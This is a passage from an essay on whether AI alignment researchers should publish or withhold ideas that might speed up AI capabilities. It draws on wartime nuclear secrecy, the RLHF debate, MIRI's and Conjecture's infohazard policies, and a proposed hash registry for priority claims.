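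Bothe's figure was too high partly because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The bigger problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a reactor. By the modern calculation, impurities caused more than half the absorption in Bothe's graphite. He looked for them by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during the burning. Fermi had tried the same test two weeks earlier and was just as puzzled by the missing boron.

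Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron in April 1941. In its February 1942 review of the project, the German army acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite, because it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". The Americans made purer graphite largely because a company in Pennsylvania had found a local petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, with unusually little boron. In May 1942 a test pile made with this graphite came within half a percent of sustaining a chain reaction. Until then, Szilard and Fermi had also been seriously considering other moderators. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelworks needed the other kinds of coke.

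If Fermi had published, Bothe would have seen a figure less than half his own and would have had good reason to suspect impurities immediately. That might have saved the Germans three months on a question they answered anyway, ten months before the army made its decision, but it would not have given them cleaner coke. Park and colleagues therefore have the better argument about Germany. But Weart also thought the figure could have redirected British and Soviet physicists, who had neglected carbon too, and *Myths of Nuclear Graphite* does not discuss them. The Soviet Union also lacked enough uranium for a graphite reactor and could not have obtained it during the war, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

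Withholding a result delays a rival only if the result is what the rival lacks. Germany lacked pure graphite, so keeping the result secret did little to delay it. AI companies, however, already have the processors and the engineers, and may lack only a good idea. The graphite case is therefore a poor argument for publishing the half page of notes, even if Park and colleagues are right about every detail.

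### A published method and a secret answer

The closest parallel to the notes is the calculation of how much uranium a bomb needs. Physicists at first assumed it would take tons. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, worked out that kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough. They reported this in a secret memorandum to the British government, but their method came from a paper Peierls had already published, after wondering whether he should.

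In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, working in Leningrad, used the paper for their own calculation and concluded that 10 kilograms would be enough. They had this result by 1941, when the German invasion interrupted their work. Withholding the memorandum therefore kept the answer from them for about a year, and the published method was all they needed to find it.

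German physicists never made the same calculation properly. Heisenberg was still unclear about the amount in August 1945, when he heard the news of Hiroshima as a prisoner in England. Historians disagree about whether he had hidden the answer, had never really tried to find it, or was bad at this sort of physics. One capable group rediscovered the result in about a year, while another failed to find it during the whole war. A single estimate of rediscovery time, such as the 20 days in the earlier break-even calculation, doesn't show how widely that time can vary.

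Spies also told Moscow that a bomb was feasible. A British committee reached that conclusion in July 1941, and a Soviet agent had delivered its report by October. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942, and it stayed small until Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on. Soviet scientists had first promised a bomb in two years. Even with the American design, it took a four-year crash programme in which hundreds of thousands of people mined uranium and built plants.

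### Leaks by accident and by silence

Some information that people wanted to keep secret was published because its authors did not realise it was sensitive. In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard about a paper in which Turner predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published an experiment that demonstrated the first step of the same route. They had been studying new elements and had not connected their work with fission.

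The protests that followed helped another physicist, Gregory Breit, set up a committee that read American papers on fission before journals could print them. Within weeks it had stopped journals from publishing anything sensitive. But Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to start its own.

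Flerov's letter, often cited as proof that withholding papers reveals secret work, may have changed nothing. According to the review of Holloway's book, the letter is unlikely to have made a difference alone, and the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* adds that Stalin may never have seen it. The stolen British report had already been in Moscow for half a year when Flerov wrote. Soviet scientists had also raised the alarm without relying on missing papers. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued for military work on atomic energy more than a year before Flerov's letter, citing numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad.

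Flerov could draw his conclusion because papers in a busy field had suddenly stopped appearing. A researcher who withholds half a page leaves no such gap unless she announces that she is withholding something, but an institute that stops publishing is easier to notice.

### How often people find the same thing

None of the groups in this table had seen the others' results when they reached their own.

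| Result | Who found it | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fission releases neutrons | Paris and New York | Weeks at most |
| A reactor can work, given a suitable moderator | Physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union | About nine months at most |
| Kilograms of uranium-235 are enough for a bomb | Birmingham and Leningrad | About a year |
| Graphite ash contains less boron than expected | New York and Heidelberg | Two weeks |

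Sociologists have found many cases in other fields of people independently making the same discovery or invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148. In 1961 Robert Merton discussed a collection of 264, most with two discoverers but a couple with nine. He thought even this collection was an undercount, because people often abandon a line of work when someone else publishes first, and nobody learns that they were about to succeed.

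These lists show that duplication is common, but we can't calculate a rate from them because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. They also include only successes. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics in 1939, and almost everyone who could work on it wanted to. A second person may take much longer to discover a shortcut for an agent theory that a few dozen people follow.

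None of these cases measures how long rediscovery takes in agent theory. The closest evidence is the Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI, which came nine years after the equation and three years after the later of the two main techniques it uses. Nothing was withheld in that time, yet people who knew the equation still needed years to find a good way to approximate it. This is only one case, but it suggests that a withheld heuristic in this field could stay unknown for years rather than weeks, at least when humans are doing the searching.

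### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The most disputed case of safety research that may have sped up AI is RLHF, the training on people's judgements that one of Leake's readers brought up. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. The method clearly had influence, but showing that it sped up AI would require evidence that a product as successful as ChatGPT would otherwise have come later.

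In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thinks that a simpler method, training the model to imitate good answers, works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became profitable. More generally, he expects safety researchers to account for little of the progress in capabilities, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up.

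A critic commenting on Christiano's post replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit because it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier model GPT-3. The critic also doubted that anyone else was about to do the same, because the only other capabilities laboratory to set up RLHF since GPT-3 was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

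Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. People would have found out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they gave numbers. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 percent of a year's investment in AI, counting investment as broadly as the critic did. He guessed that artificial general intelligence would come one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, expecting more of the new money to go directly into building such systems. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share must be smaller.

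These guesses are a useful check on the earlier model of the half page, in which the notes would save capabilities researchers 60 days if they worked. A harsh critic thinks the world gained about that much from the most successful AI product of its time. Few unpublished shortcuts are likely to be worth as much, so an author who estimates 60 days should be able to explain why hers is.

The commenters looked for evidence on whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, but the two models may also have differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic pointed to Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people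 believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, so this example doesn't settle the question either.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good for alignment either, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so he still has to show that alignment gained more than capabilities did. The main benefit he cites is that researchers could go on to test more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He admits that this needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF.

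The critic's best argument also weakens the case against publishing. OpenAI described RLHF publicly in 2017, and rival companies could have copied it at any time in the next five years. If the critic is right that hardly any did, publication didn't help them much. OpenAI, by contrast, employed people who had built the tools and could build them into a product. RLHF may therefore be a better warning about where safety researchers work than about what they publish. Christiano says the stronger argument against people like him is that they helped to train language models.

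### Induction heads

In one case from interpretability research, outside designers did use a published result. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. Later that year the designers of H3, an alternative to the standard transformer architecture, built a small test based on this finding. The test helped them see that existing models of their type were bad at recalling earlier words, and they changed the design to fix this. The designers of Mamba, a later architecture of the same family, used a version of the test in 2023.

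This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's view that interpretability is probably useful for capabilities in proportion to how useful it is for alignment. Someone who understands why a model works can try to build one that works better.

Still, the H3 designers had a second test, associative recall, in which a model has to remember which value went with which key. It measures nearly the same ability as the first test, and researchers had used it on neural networks since at least 2014, so the designers might have found the same weakness without hearing of induction heads. Their citation shows that they read the paper and found it relevant, but not how many weeks it saved them. That depends on what they would have tried without it, which they may not know themselves.

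### When AI systems do the research

In early 1939 only two groups in the world were looking for fission neutrons in the right way. AI systems could greatly increase the number of searchers. Suppose people alone would take two years on average to find the researcher's shortcut, and AI systems multiply the number of serious attempts by ten. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, the average falls to about ten weeks.

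Anthropic and OpenAI say that their systems already do a good deal of research. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies reported on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security noted that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

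Even if these figures are accurate, they measure how much work the systems do, not how often they come up with an idea that nobody gave them. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. The half page is valuable because it picks out one thing to try from hundreds. A system that needs a well-defined task might never arrive at the shortcut, but it could be very good at finding the missing heuristic once a person showed it the notes.

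For now, AI systems may strengthen the case for withholding. They make it more likely that a company can finish a partial idea, which raises *q*, the chance that the notes speed up capabilities, but they help less with finding the idea. The case weakens if the systems start to choose their own problems, because the company might then find the shortcut within weeks even if the researcher doesn't post it. Withholding it would then mostly keep it from other safety researchers, who have fewer machines.

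A researcher who withholds an idea may not be able to tell when others have found it, so she could keep it private long after the people she is hiding it from have worked it out themselves. Steven Byrnes planned to keep an idea private until someone else published it, and then to talk about it freely. But a company whose systems find a valuable shortcut has its own reasons not to publish it. Fermi and Bothe ran the same test on graphite within two weeks of each other, and neither told the other.

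## How researchers and organisations restrict access

A researcher who decides to withhold the half page of notes still has to work out who may read them, who can release them later and what to do if they leak. Two alignment organisations have published rules for this, while researchers who work alone have had to improvise. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private, but said little about how it would make exceptions. Conjecture published a step-by-step procedure in 2022, with lists of names and a role for outside reviewers.

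### MIRI's default

In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares explained that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Most academic institutes publish unless somebody finds a reason not to. Under MIRI's rule, a researcher who wanted to publish a result would have to name the good it would do, but could keep it private without showing that it was dangerous.

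Soares did not say who would make these decisions or how many people had to agree. He came closest in a footnote about closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that no idea would leave except perhaps after a long bureaucratic process and "with everyone's active support". That gives each person a veto, so one mistaken objector could keep a useful idea from getting out.

The policy mattered most for a programme that MIRI had started in 2017. Soares and his colleagues wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. They wanted it to be about as widely applicable, but much easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal. They also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and explored alignment problems in software, much of it written in the programming language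 Haskell. MIRI's older research on agent foundations continued alongside this work.

MIRI turned its ideas about agents into code in the new programme, so a shortcut like the one in the notes would most likely turn up there. A good alternative to gradient descent would interest every AI company. Soares nevertheless guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the research, and he said it couldn't be used to sort pictures of cats any time soon.

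One of Soares's reasons for the policy was that MIRI expected to make faster progress if its researchers didn't stop to explain their work to a wide audience. He had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is roughly the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons at least as well as it does. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer putting much time into papers. He gave no sign that he thought the result was dangerous, and it seems to have stayed private because writing it up was a low priority. Some of what looks like secrecy at MIRI may have the same explanation.

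Soares also thought that half-formed ideas would be of little use to anyone else. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines of mathematics. Soares thought MIRI's work at the time was at best like Faraday's notes, and that most scientists could wait for the three lines. But Maxwell arrived at those lines by reading Faraday, so the example is an odd one to use in favour of keeping notes private.

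This reason is also hard to reconcile with another reason, that MIRI's ideas might help capabilities researchers. Both can be true only if the ideas are useless now but become powerful once somebody has refined them. Soares feared roughly this when he compared some insights to probability theory, which is why he wanted delays that might be very long.

Delay also kept MIRI's choices open. It could decide later which results to develop further, and whether to give each one to the public, to other closed safety groups or only to people with a strong commitment to security and the common good. The researcher with the notes has the same option when she waits a month. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a result, and the more likely someone was to waste effort finding it again. (He claimed as well that people think more freely in private,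 and he expected the policy to have substantial costs.)

He said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, not to give an argument that would lead any rational person to the same strategy. MIRI could also follow the policy more easily than before, because it now left outreach largely to others and had more money. A newcomer who needs publications to find a job is in a very different position.

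### What became of the research

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the part of the private research that had excited him most had "largely failed". By this he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that Soares thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might come. MIRI had reported steady progress a year earlier but was disappointed with the concrete results. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments.

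The failure is weak evidence about whether MIRI was right to keep the work private. Outsiders can't tell which of the three explanations is correct, because they haven't seen the theory or the code. Publication could still have been harmful, because an approach that fails as a route to alignment might contain something an AI company could use. But MIRI has not described any specific danger that it averted by keeping the work private, and it could hardly do so without revealing some of what it withheld.

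By 2020 MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default. It still published some theories of agents, and it named two of them as its most interesting public work that year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how one divides up a situation, whereas the traditional model takes the boundary for granted. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which Leake later listed as good to publish. Both theories are far from being working programs. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers can't infer from these theories what the private work was like.

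In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) described having "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands.

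A halt of this kind would partly achieve what MIRI had once hoped to achieve by keeping its own results private. While no company could lawfully build a large system, publishing the half page with the shortcut would also save capabilities researchers few days or none. However, the post would still be available if the agreement broke down, and a secret project could use it in the meantime.

### Conjecture's three levels

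Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is more useful to anyone who wants a procedure to copy. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in London in 2021 to work on alignment. They studied large language models and expected some of their staff to come across ways to make them more powerful. They published the policy partly so that others could hold them to it, and partly so that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely.

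The policy covers only information that bears directly on the capabilities of AGI. It does not cover facts that would merely embarrass the company. That partly meets the complaint that an organisation could call its own misconduct a hazard, though outsiders still have to trust the company to apply the label honestly. Conjecture presumes that five kinds of leak are hazardous:

- code that trains neural networks faster
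- a new technique that trains them faster
- a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a known technique for training networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

The last two items are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, since the technique is already in the literature. The third item matters most for theories of agents. Under it, a theory is hazardous if techniques follow from it, so the list would not cover an equation like AIXI's but might cover an explanation of how to approximate it for a language model.

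Conjecture classifies its work as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project is open to one or more loosely defined groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and of one other laboratory. Anyone may see public information, which the company assumes it can never take back. Conjecture advises staff to use the private level sparingly, because nobody can say exactly who belongs to the group.

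Where possible, Conjecture applies the levels to whole projects or collections of code, because single ideas are very hard to track and people find it easier to remember one secret than a hundred. It accepts the drawback that harmless details become secret along with the dangerous ones.

Suppose the researcher worked at Conjecture and brought in her half page. She would first talk to the "infohazard coordinator", who at the time was Leahy, the chief executive. They would discuss what the notes cover, where copies exist, who knows about them and who ought to know, and then choose a level. If she asked for the project to be secret, Leahy would have to agree unless he could show that the case was too complicated to approve immediately. Work that could conceivably advance capabilities is supposed to start out secret anyway.

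Next, she would create an access document listing everyone who knows the secret and any details they have all agreed to share with others. She would move the notes to a folder that only those people could open, and from then on would discuss the idea aloud instead of in writing where possible. Conjecture concedes that the access document is itself a minor security risk, because anyone who stole it would learn whom to approach.

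A researcher who wants to bring in a colleague discusses it with the project leader and then gives every current member a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection. He can also refuse someone all the members want, but he is meant to do so only if he has private information about that person.

### Who has to agree to a release

The rules for changing a project's level make secrecy much easier to add than to remove.

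| Change | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- |
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Nobody, as a rule, because Conjecture advises against trying |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |

Conjecture's policy requires it to show a secret to a few outsiders it trusts, so that it can get advice without disclosing the secret widely. It considered Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this role, but was still asking people when it published the policy. An edited version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the requirement but omits the names. It is therefore unclear whether a standing group of reviewers ever existed.

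These rules are very strict. Suppose a secret project has three members, a coordinator and four outside reviewers, and each person independently misjudges an idea 20 percent of the time. Moving an idea from secret to public requires approval from all three members and the coordinator, and then from three of the four reviewers, if that counts as a strong majority. A harmful idea would pass about once in 23,000 attempts, but a useful one would pass only about a third of the time.

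That would be a sensible trade if a harmful release were thousands of times worse than the loss of a useful idea. Conjecture thinks a leak could be catastrophic, but it also says that some hazards "are not that bad to spill", and that people usually can't tell in advance which ones. The calculation also makes the procedure look better than it is, because reviewers whom the company already trusts probably share many of its assumptions, so their approval would be weaker evidence than the independent verdicts in the example.

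The coordinator has a great deal of power under this arrangement, because he alone has access to every secret. Ideally, other people don't even know how many secrets there are. Conjecture saw an advantage in this, because whoever runs the company should know what it is working on and what it is deliberately leaving alone. But an engineer who worried that the company's secret projects, taken together, did more harm than good would have no way to find out.

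Leahy also decides whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture immediately dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, but promises leniency for honest mistakes. If Leahy himself came under suspicion, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside help. Everyone who knew the secret could follow the process.

The policy provides the five examples, a default and a person to ask, but no method for judging whether an idea is dangerous. The researcher and Leahy would still have to estimate *q*, the chance that her notes speed up capabilities. The procedure only ensures that they do so before anyone else hears about the notes. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines for choosing a level after trying the policy for some months.

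### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture justifies its restrictions with a calculation. If each of 30 people independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. The first row of the table below shows the company's figures for three levels of reliability, and the other rows apply the same formula to smaller groups.

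| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |

The company concludes that its secrets will leak if it shares them with everyone. That follows for the two lower levels of reliability, but at 99 percent the secrets are still more likely to be kept than leaked.

The assumption that people leak independently of each other is also questionable, because colleagues pick up each other's habits. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everyone in the office is perfectly reliable, and otherwise each person is only 90 percent reliable. The average reliability is still 95 percent, but the chance that none of the 30 people leaks anything rises from 21 percent to 52 percent. Conjecture's figures are therefore probably too pessimistic if its guesses about individuals are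 right.

The case for small groups doesn't depend on the exact numbers. At 95 percent reliability, a secret that 30 people know has a 79 percent chance of getting out, while one that five people know has a 23 percent chance. Splitting the staff into groups of five doesn't make anybody more discreet, but each indiscretion then exposes one project instead of all of them. (The coordinator is the exception, since he knows everything.)

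Secrets also become harder to keep over time. If each of five people has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret in any given year, it has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Conjecture notes that this is less of a concern for people with short timelines, because the secret doesn't have to last as long. MIRI contemplated very long delays, so even a small, reliable group might not have kept a secret for long enough.

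The policy is meant to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies, and Conjecture advises its staff on the everyday situations in which these leaks happen. Online documents keep their editing history, so later readers may still be able to see deleted text. Conjecture advises employees not to tell romantic partners about a secret project, because everyone else on the project would then have to trust those partners too. Stress and loneliness make leaks more likely, particularly when a person's main project is secret and none of their friends at work are on it.

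In one of Conjecture's examples, an employee is having coffee with someone from the alignment community, who mentions a very good idea related to the employee's secret project. The two may never get another chance to talk. Conjecture advises the employee to say nothing about the project, since any exception has to go through the usual process, but the employee is free to find out how far the other person has got.

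This gives a secretive researcher some chance of learning that other people have found her idea. But if everyone at the table followed the same advice, nobody would mention the idea.

Conjecture also wants its staff to be honest that it has secrets. If asked directly, they should admit that they follow a policy of hiding certain things and explain why. Otherwise, they should talk about other work and avoid hinting that there is a hazard. However, an employee who changes the subject often enough will lead some listeners to suspect one.

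### Whether the policy lasted, and whether others shared it

The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, but that doesn't show anyone still followed it. According to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI names him as its US Director and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Like MIRI, he has moved from protecting one organisation's secrets to asking governments to stop everyone from developing superintelligent AI.

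His departure exposes a gap in the procedure. The original version named a successor in case the coordinator left, and the edited version specified the successor by office, but neither version has a rule for what happens to the secrets if the company closes. The people listed on the access documents would still know them. Conjecture asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and former employees might keep quiet because of those agreements or out of conscience. But nobody would be left to release an idea that had become safe, or to tell the people keeping it secret that someone else had published it.

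A policy shared by several organisations might outlast any one of them. It would also guard against the unilateralist's curse, because otherwise the organisation with the loosest rules decides for all of them. Kosoy called for a shared policy in 2020, and was later among those who gave Conjecture feedback on its own policy.

Conjecture designed its policy to allow cooperation between organisations. When two organisations work on a secret together, the coordinators of both have access, and the organisations agree on someone to settle disputes about release. Conjecture admitted that trust between organisations rested mostly on the fear of a ruined reputation, though it thought this fear was enough in such a small field. Other groups were supportive in conversation, but a year later Conjecture knew of none that had publicly committed to a similar policy.

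Anthropic, which is far larger than Conjecture, has said that it decides case by case what to publish. This suits a company whose results range from harmless observations to improvements in training, because reviewers can weigh each result without fitting it into one of Conjecture's three categories. However, a promise to review each case doesn't commit the company to any particular outcome. Outsiders can check whether Conjecture's rules required a unanimous vote, but they can't check whether a case-by-case review went as it should have unless the company also publishes its criteria and some of its decisions. Such a company also has commercial reasons to keep its best methods private, so outsiders who see that it has withheld a result can't tell whether the reason was caution or competition.

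### Posts for chosen readers

A researcher who works alone has no coordinator and no list of approved colleagues. Tamsin Leake's *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* (2022) described her difficulty, two years before she asked everyone to stop posting ideas about AI. She wrote posts to avoid repeating her explanations, to think more clearly and to get comments from readers. But more and more of what she wanted to write seemed likely to help capabilities research.

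She asked for a platform, or a new LessWrong feature, that would let an author choose which people or groups could read a post, perhaps with a small warning sign beside the title. She said she would trust Yudkowsky to read anything of hers, but could not reasonably send him a private message every time she wrote something.

A single list of trusted users would not be enough. Leake pointed out that being able to write a post for important people to read doesn't mean she should be able to read everything else they can. She might also trust somebody with one post but not another. She suggested that authors could give whole organisations access, such as MIRI, or perhaps treat posting rights on the Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site of LessWrong, as a rough sign that a person is trustworthy.

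Conjecture's calculation is a problem for that last suggestion. Even if each reader were 99 percent likely to keep quiet, the chance that 100 readers would all do so is only 37 percent. A forum could also do harm by showing the warning sign to people who can't open the post. If they can see the title too, they learn that a particular author has found something dangerous on a particular subject.

In the meantime Leake used unlisted posts, which are ordinary web pages that don't appear in any index, so in practice only people with the link can find them. She sent the links to people whom she trusted with hazardous information and whom it was socially acceptable for her to message about her new posts. She called the group very small.

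The second condition selects for people who already know the author, not for safety or expertise, and those people may not be the best able to tell her that her shortcut is worthless. An unlisted post also lacks most of the safeguards in Conjecture's access document. Any reader can forward the link, the author has no complete list of who has seen the page, and nobody has agreed to any rules about repeating it. For half a page of notes, a conversation with two colleagues under Ruthenis's rule would give her most of the benefit with less risk. The unlisted post is better for a long argument that people need to study, or for one she wants to cite in later private work.

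### A registry of hashes

Some researchers publish mainly because they fear someone else will get the credit. Frédéric Joliot had this worry in 1939, and the plan he turned down would have protected his claim only by leaving dangerous manuscripts with journal editors. Researchers can use cryptography to record the date of an idea without showing the idea to anybody.

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. With the widely used function SHA-256, the code is always 64 characters long. The code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

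The forum writer niplav and a co-author built a proposal on this in *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*. They wanted to pay people for keeping hazards to themselves, so their registry would do more than establish who was first. For the half page, it would work like this:

1. The researcher writes a description of her shortcut, the longer the better.
2. She computes the hash of the description on her own computer.
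3. She sends only the hash to the registry, which stores it.
4. She keeps the description to herself, possibly for years.
5. If someone else publishes the idea, she sends the registry her description.
6. The registry computes the hash of what she has sent and compares it with the stored one. If they match, she must have had that exact text when she made the deposit.
7. The registry estimates how dangerous the idea was, pays her and deletes both the hash and the description.

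A researcher can keep an idea secret and still be able to prove later that she had it, by publishing the hash of a written description. A long description is safer because it is harder to guess. An expert who suspected that the researcher had found a way to speed up a certain kind of search could hash thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. She can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the end of her text. She also has to keep the file exactly as it was, since changing a single comma would produce a different hash and leave her with no proof.

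Such a deposit would be useful even without payment. Ruthenis's rule lets people discuss an idea they had before a colleague told them about it, but they normally can't prove they already had it. They could if they had deposited a hash of their notes before the conversation.

The scheme has a weakness as a record of priority. A matching hash proves that the researcher had a text, but it doesn't prove that she believed it. She could deposit descriptions of a hundred incompatible shortcuts, wait to see which one worked, and reveal only that description. A registry could discourage this by charging for each deposit or by publishing how many each person has made.

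The payments are more troublesome. Niplav and the co-author suggest a formula in which *d* is the danger of the idea, *t* is the time for which the researcher kept it private, *n* is the number of people who found it, and *p* is the probability that someone else would have discovered it anyway:

payment = *d* × *t* / *n* + *p* × √*d*

Suppose the danger is 100 on some agreed scale, and she was the only finder and kept quiet for three years. If *p* is one half, she receives 300 + 5, or 305 units. The division by *n* is meant to stop her from telling her friends, because each finder gets less when there are more of them. But if she tells one friend straight away and he makes a deposit too, each of them receives 150 + 5, for a total of 310, so together they would gain 5 units by sharing the hazard.

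A second version of the formula replaces the last term with a deduction of (1 − *p*) × √*d*, to punish people who look for hazards that nobody else would have found. People no longer gain by telling a friend, but the deduction is small. Someone who deliberately works out a hazard of danger 100 that no one else would ever have discovered loses 10 units and gains 100 for every year of silence, so the gain exceeds the deduction after about five weeks.

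The paper itself lists the incentive to research and create hazards as a disadvantage, and suggests only that the right formula might counteract it. It predicts that people would exploit whatever formula was chosen, and offers its own as a pointer that is nowhere near a finished design. It also says that *p* is really hard to estimate, as are the corresponding numbers for the half page.

Even *n* is hard to find out. Two people who describe the same shortcut in different words will deposit completely different hashes, so the registry can't tell that they have the same idea until both reveal it. By then it may have paid the first person too much.

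If nobody publishes the idea, perhaps because a company has found it and kept it secret, the researcher might wait forever. The proposal lets her claim an intermediate payment, in which case the registry deletes her description and keeps the hash. But judges have to read the description to assess how dangerous it is, and they will remember it after the registry deletes it. If many people claimed early, a few judges would end up knowing the most dangerous unpublished ideas in the field, and Conjecture's small groups are supposed to prevent that kind of concentration.

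The judges would also have to quantify the danger of an untested shortcut. They could ask for an experiment, but a successful one would make the idea more hazardous and earn the researcher more money.

Niplav and the co-author had spent four hours thinking and two hours in discussion, without reviewing earlier literature. They called the scheme "Bad" because they thought its disadvantages probably outweighed its advantages in biosecurity. They took the opposite view for AI capabilities, because they thought people in that field publish hazards so freely that even a flawed incentive might help. They still urged readers not to set up such a scheme on their own, and warned that there might be many more risks they had not thought of.

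## What secrecy does to research and open discussion

MIRI kept its results private partly to keep them from AI companies and partly because it expected secrecy to help its own researchers think. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that many of them knew, in the back of their minds, that an insight into agents might lead to more powerful AI. Working out whether a particular insight could do that takes a lot of thought, which they usually hadn't done yet, so they flinched away from having the insight.

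### Thinking in closed rooms

Soares thought that researchers who considered only ideas they could share with everyone kept themselves out of a wide area that might hold most of the deep ideas they were looking for, because they had to avoid any idea that was probably safe but not certainly so. When MIRI set up closed retreats and research rooms, researchers reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. They could share an idea immediately and worry about its dangers only if somebody later wanted to publish it. Soares said this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly.

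These reports come from people who worked under the policy, including Soares, who was defending it. He doesn't say how many researchers reported the effect or describe a comparison group. A retreat also takes people away from their email and puts them with colleagues for days, which might make anybody feel freer. Soares mentions another possible cause, which is that people spend a surprising amount of effort on how their work will look to others. He adds that many startup founders say working in stealth helps them focus. A mathematician can get that benefit by working privately and publishing when she has finished.

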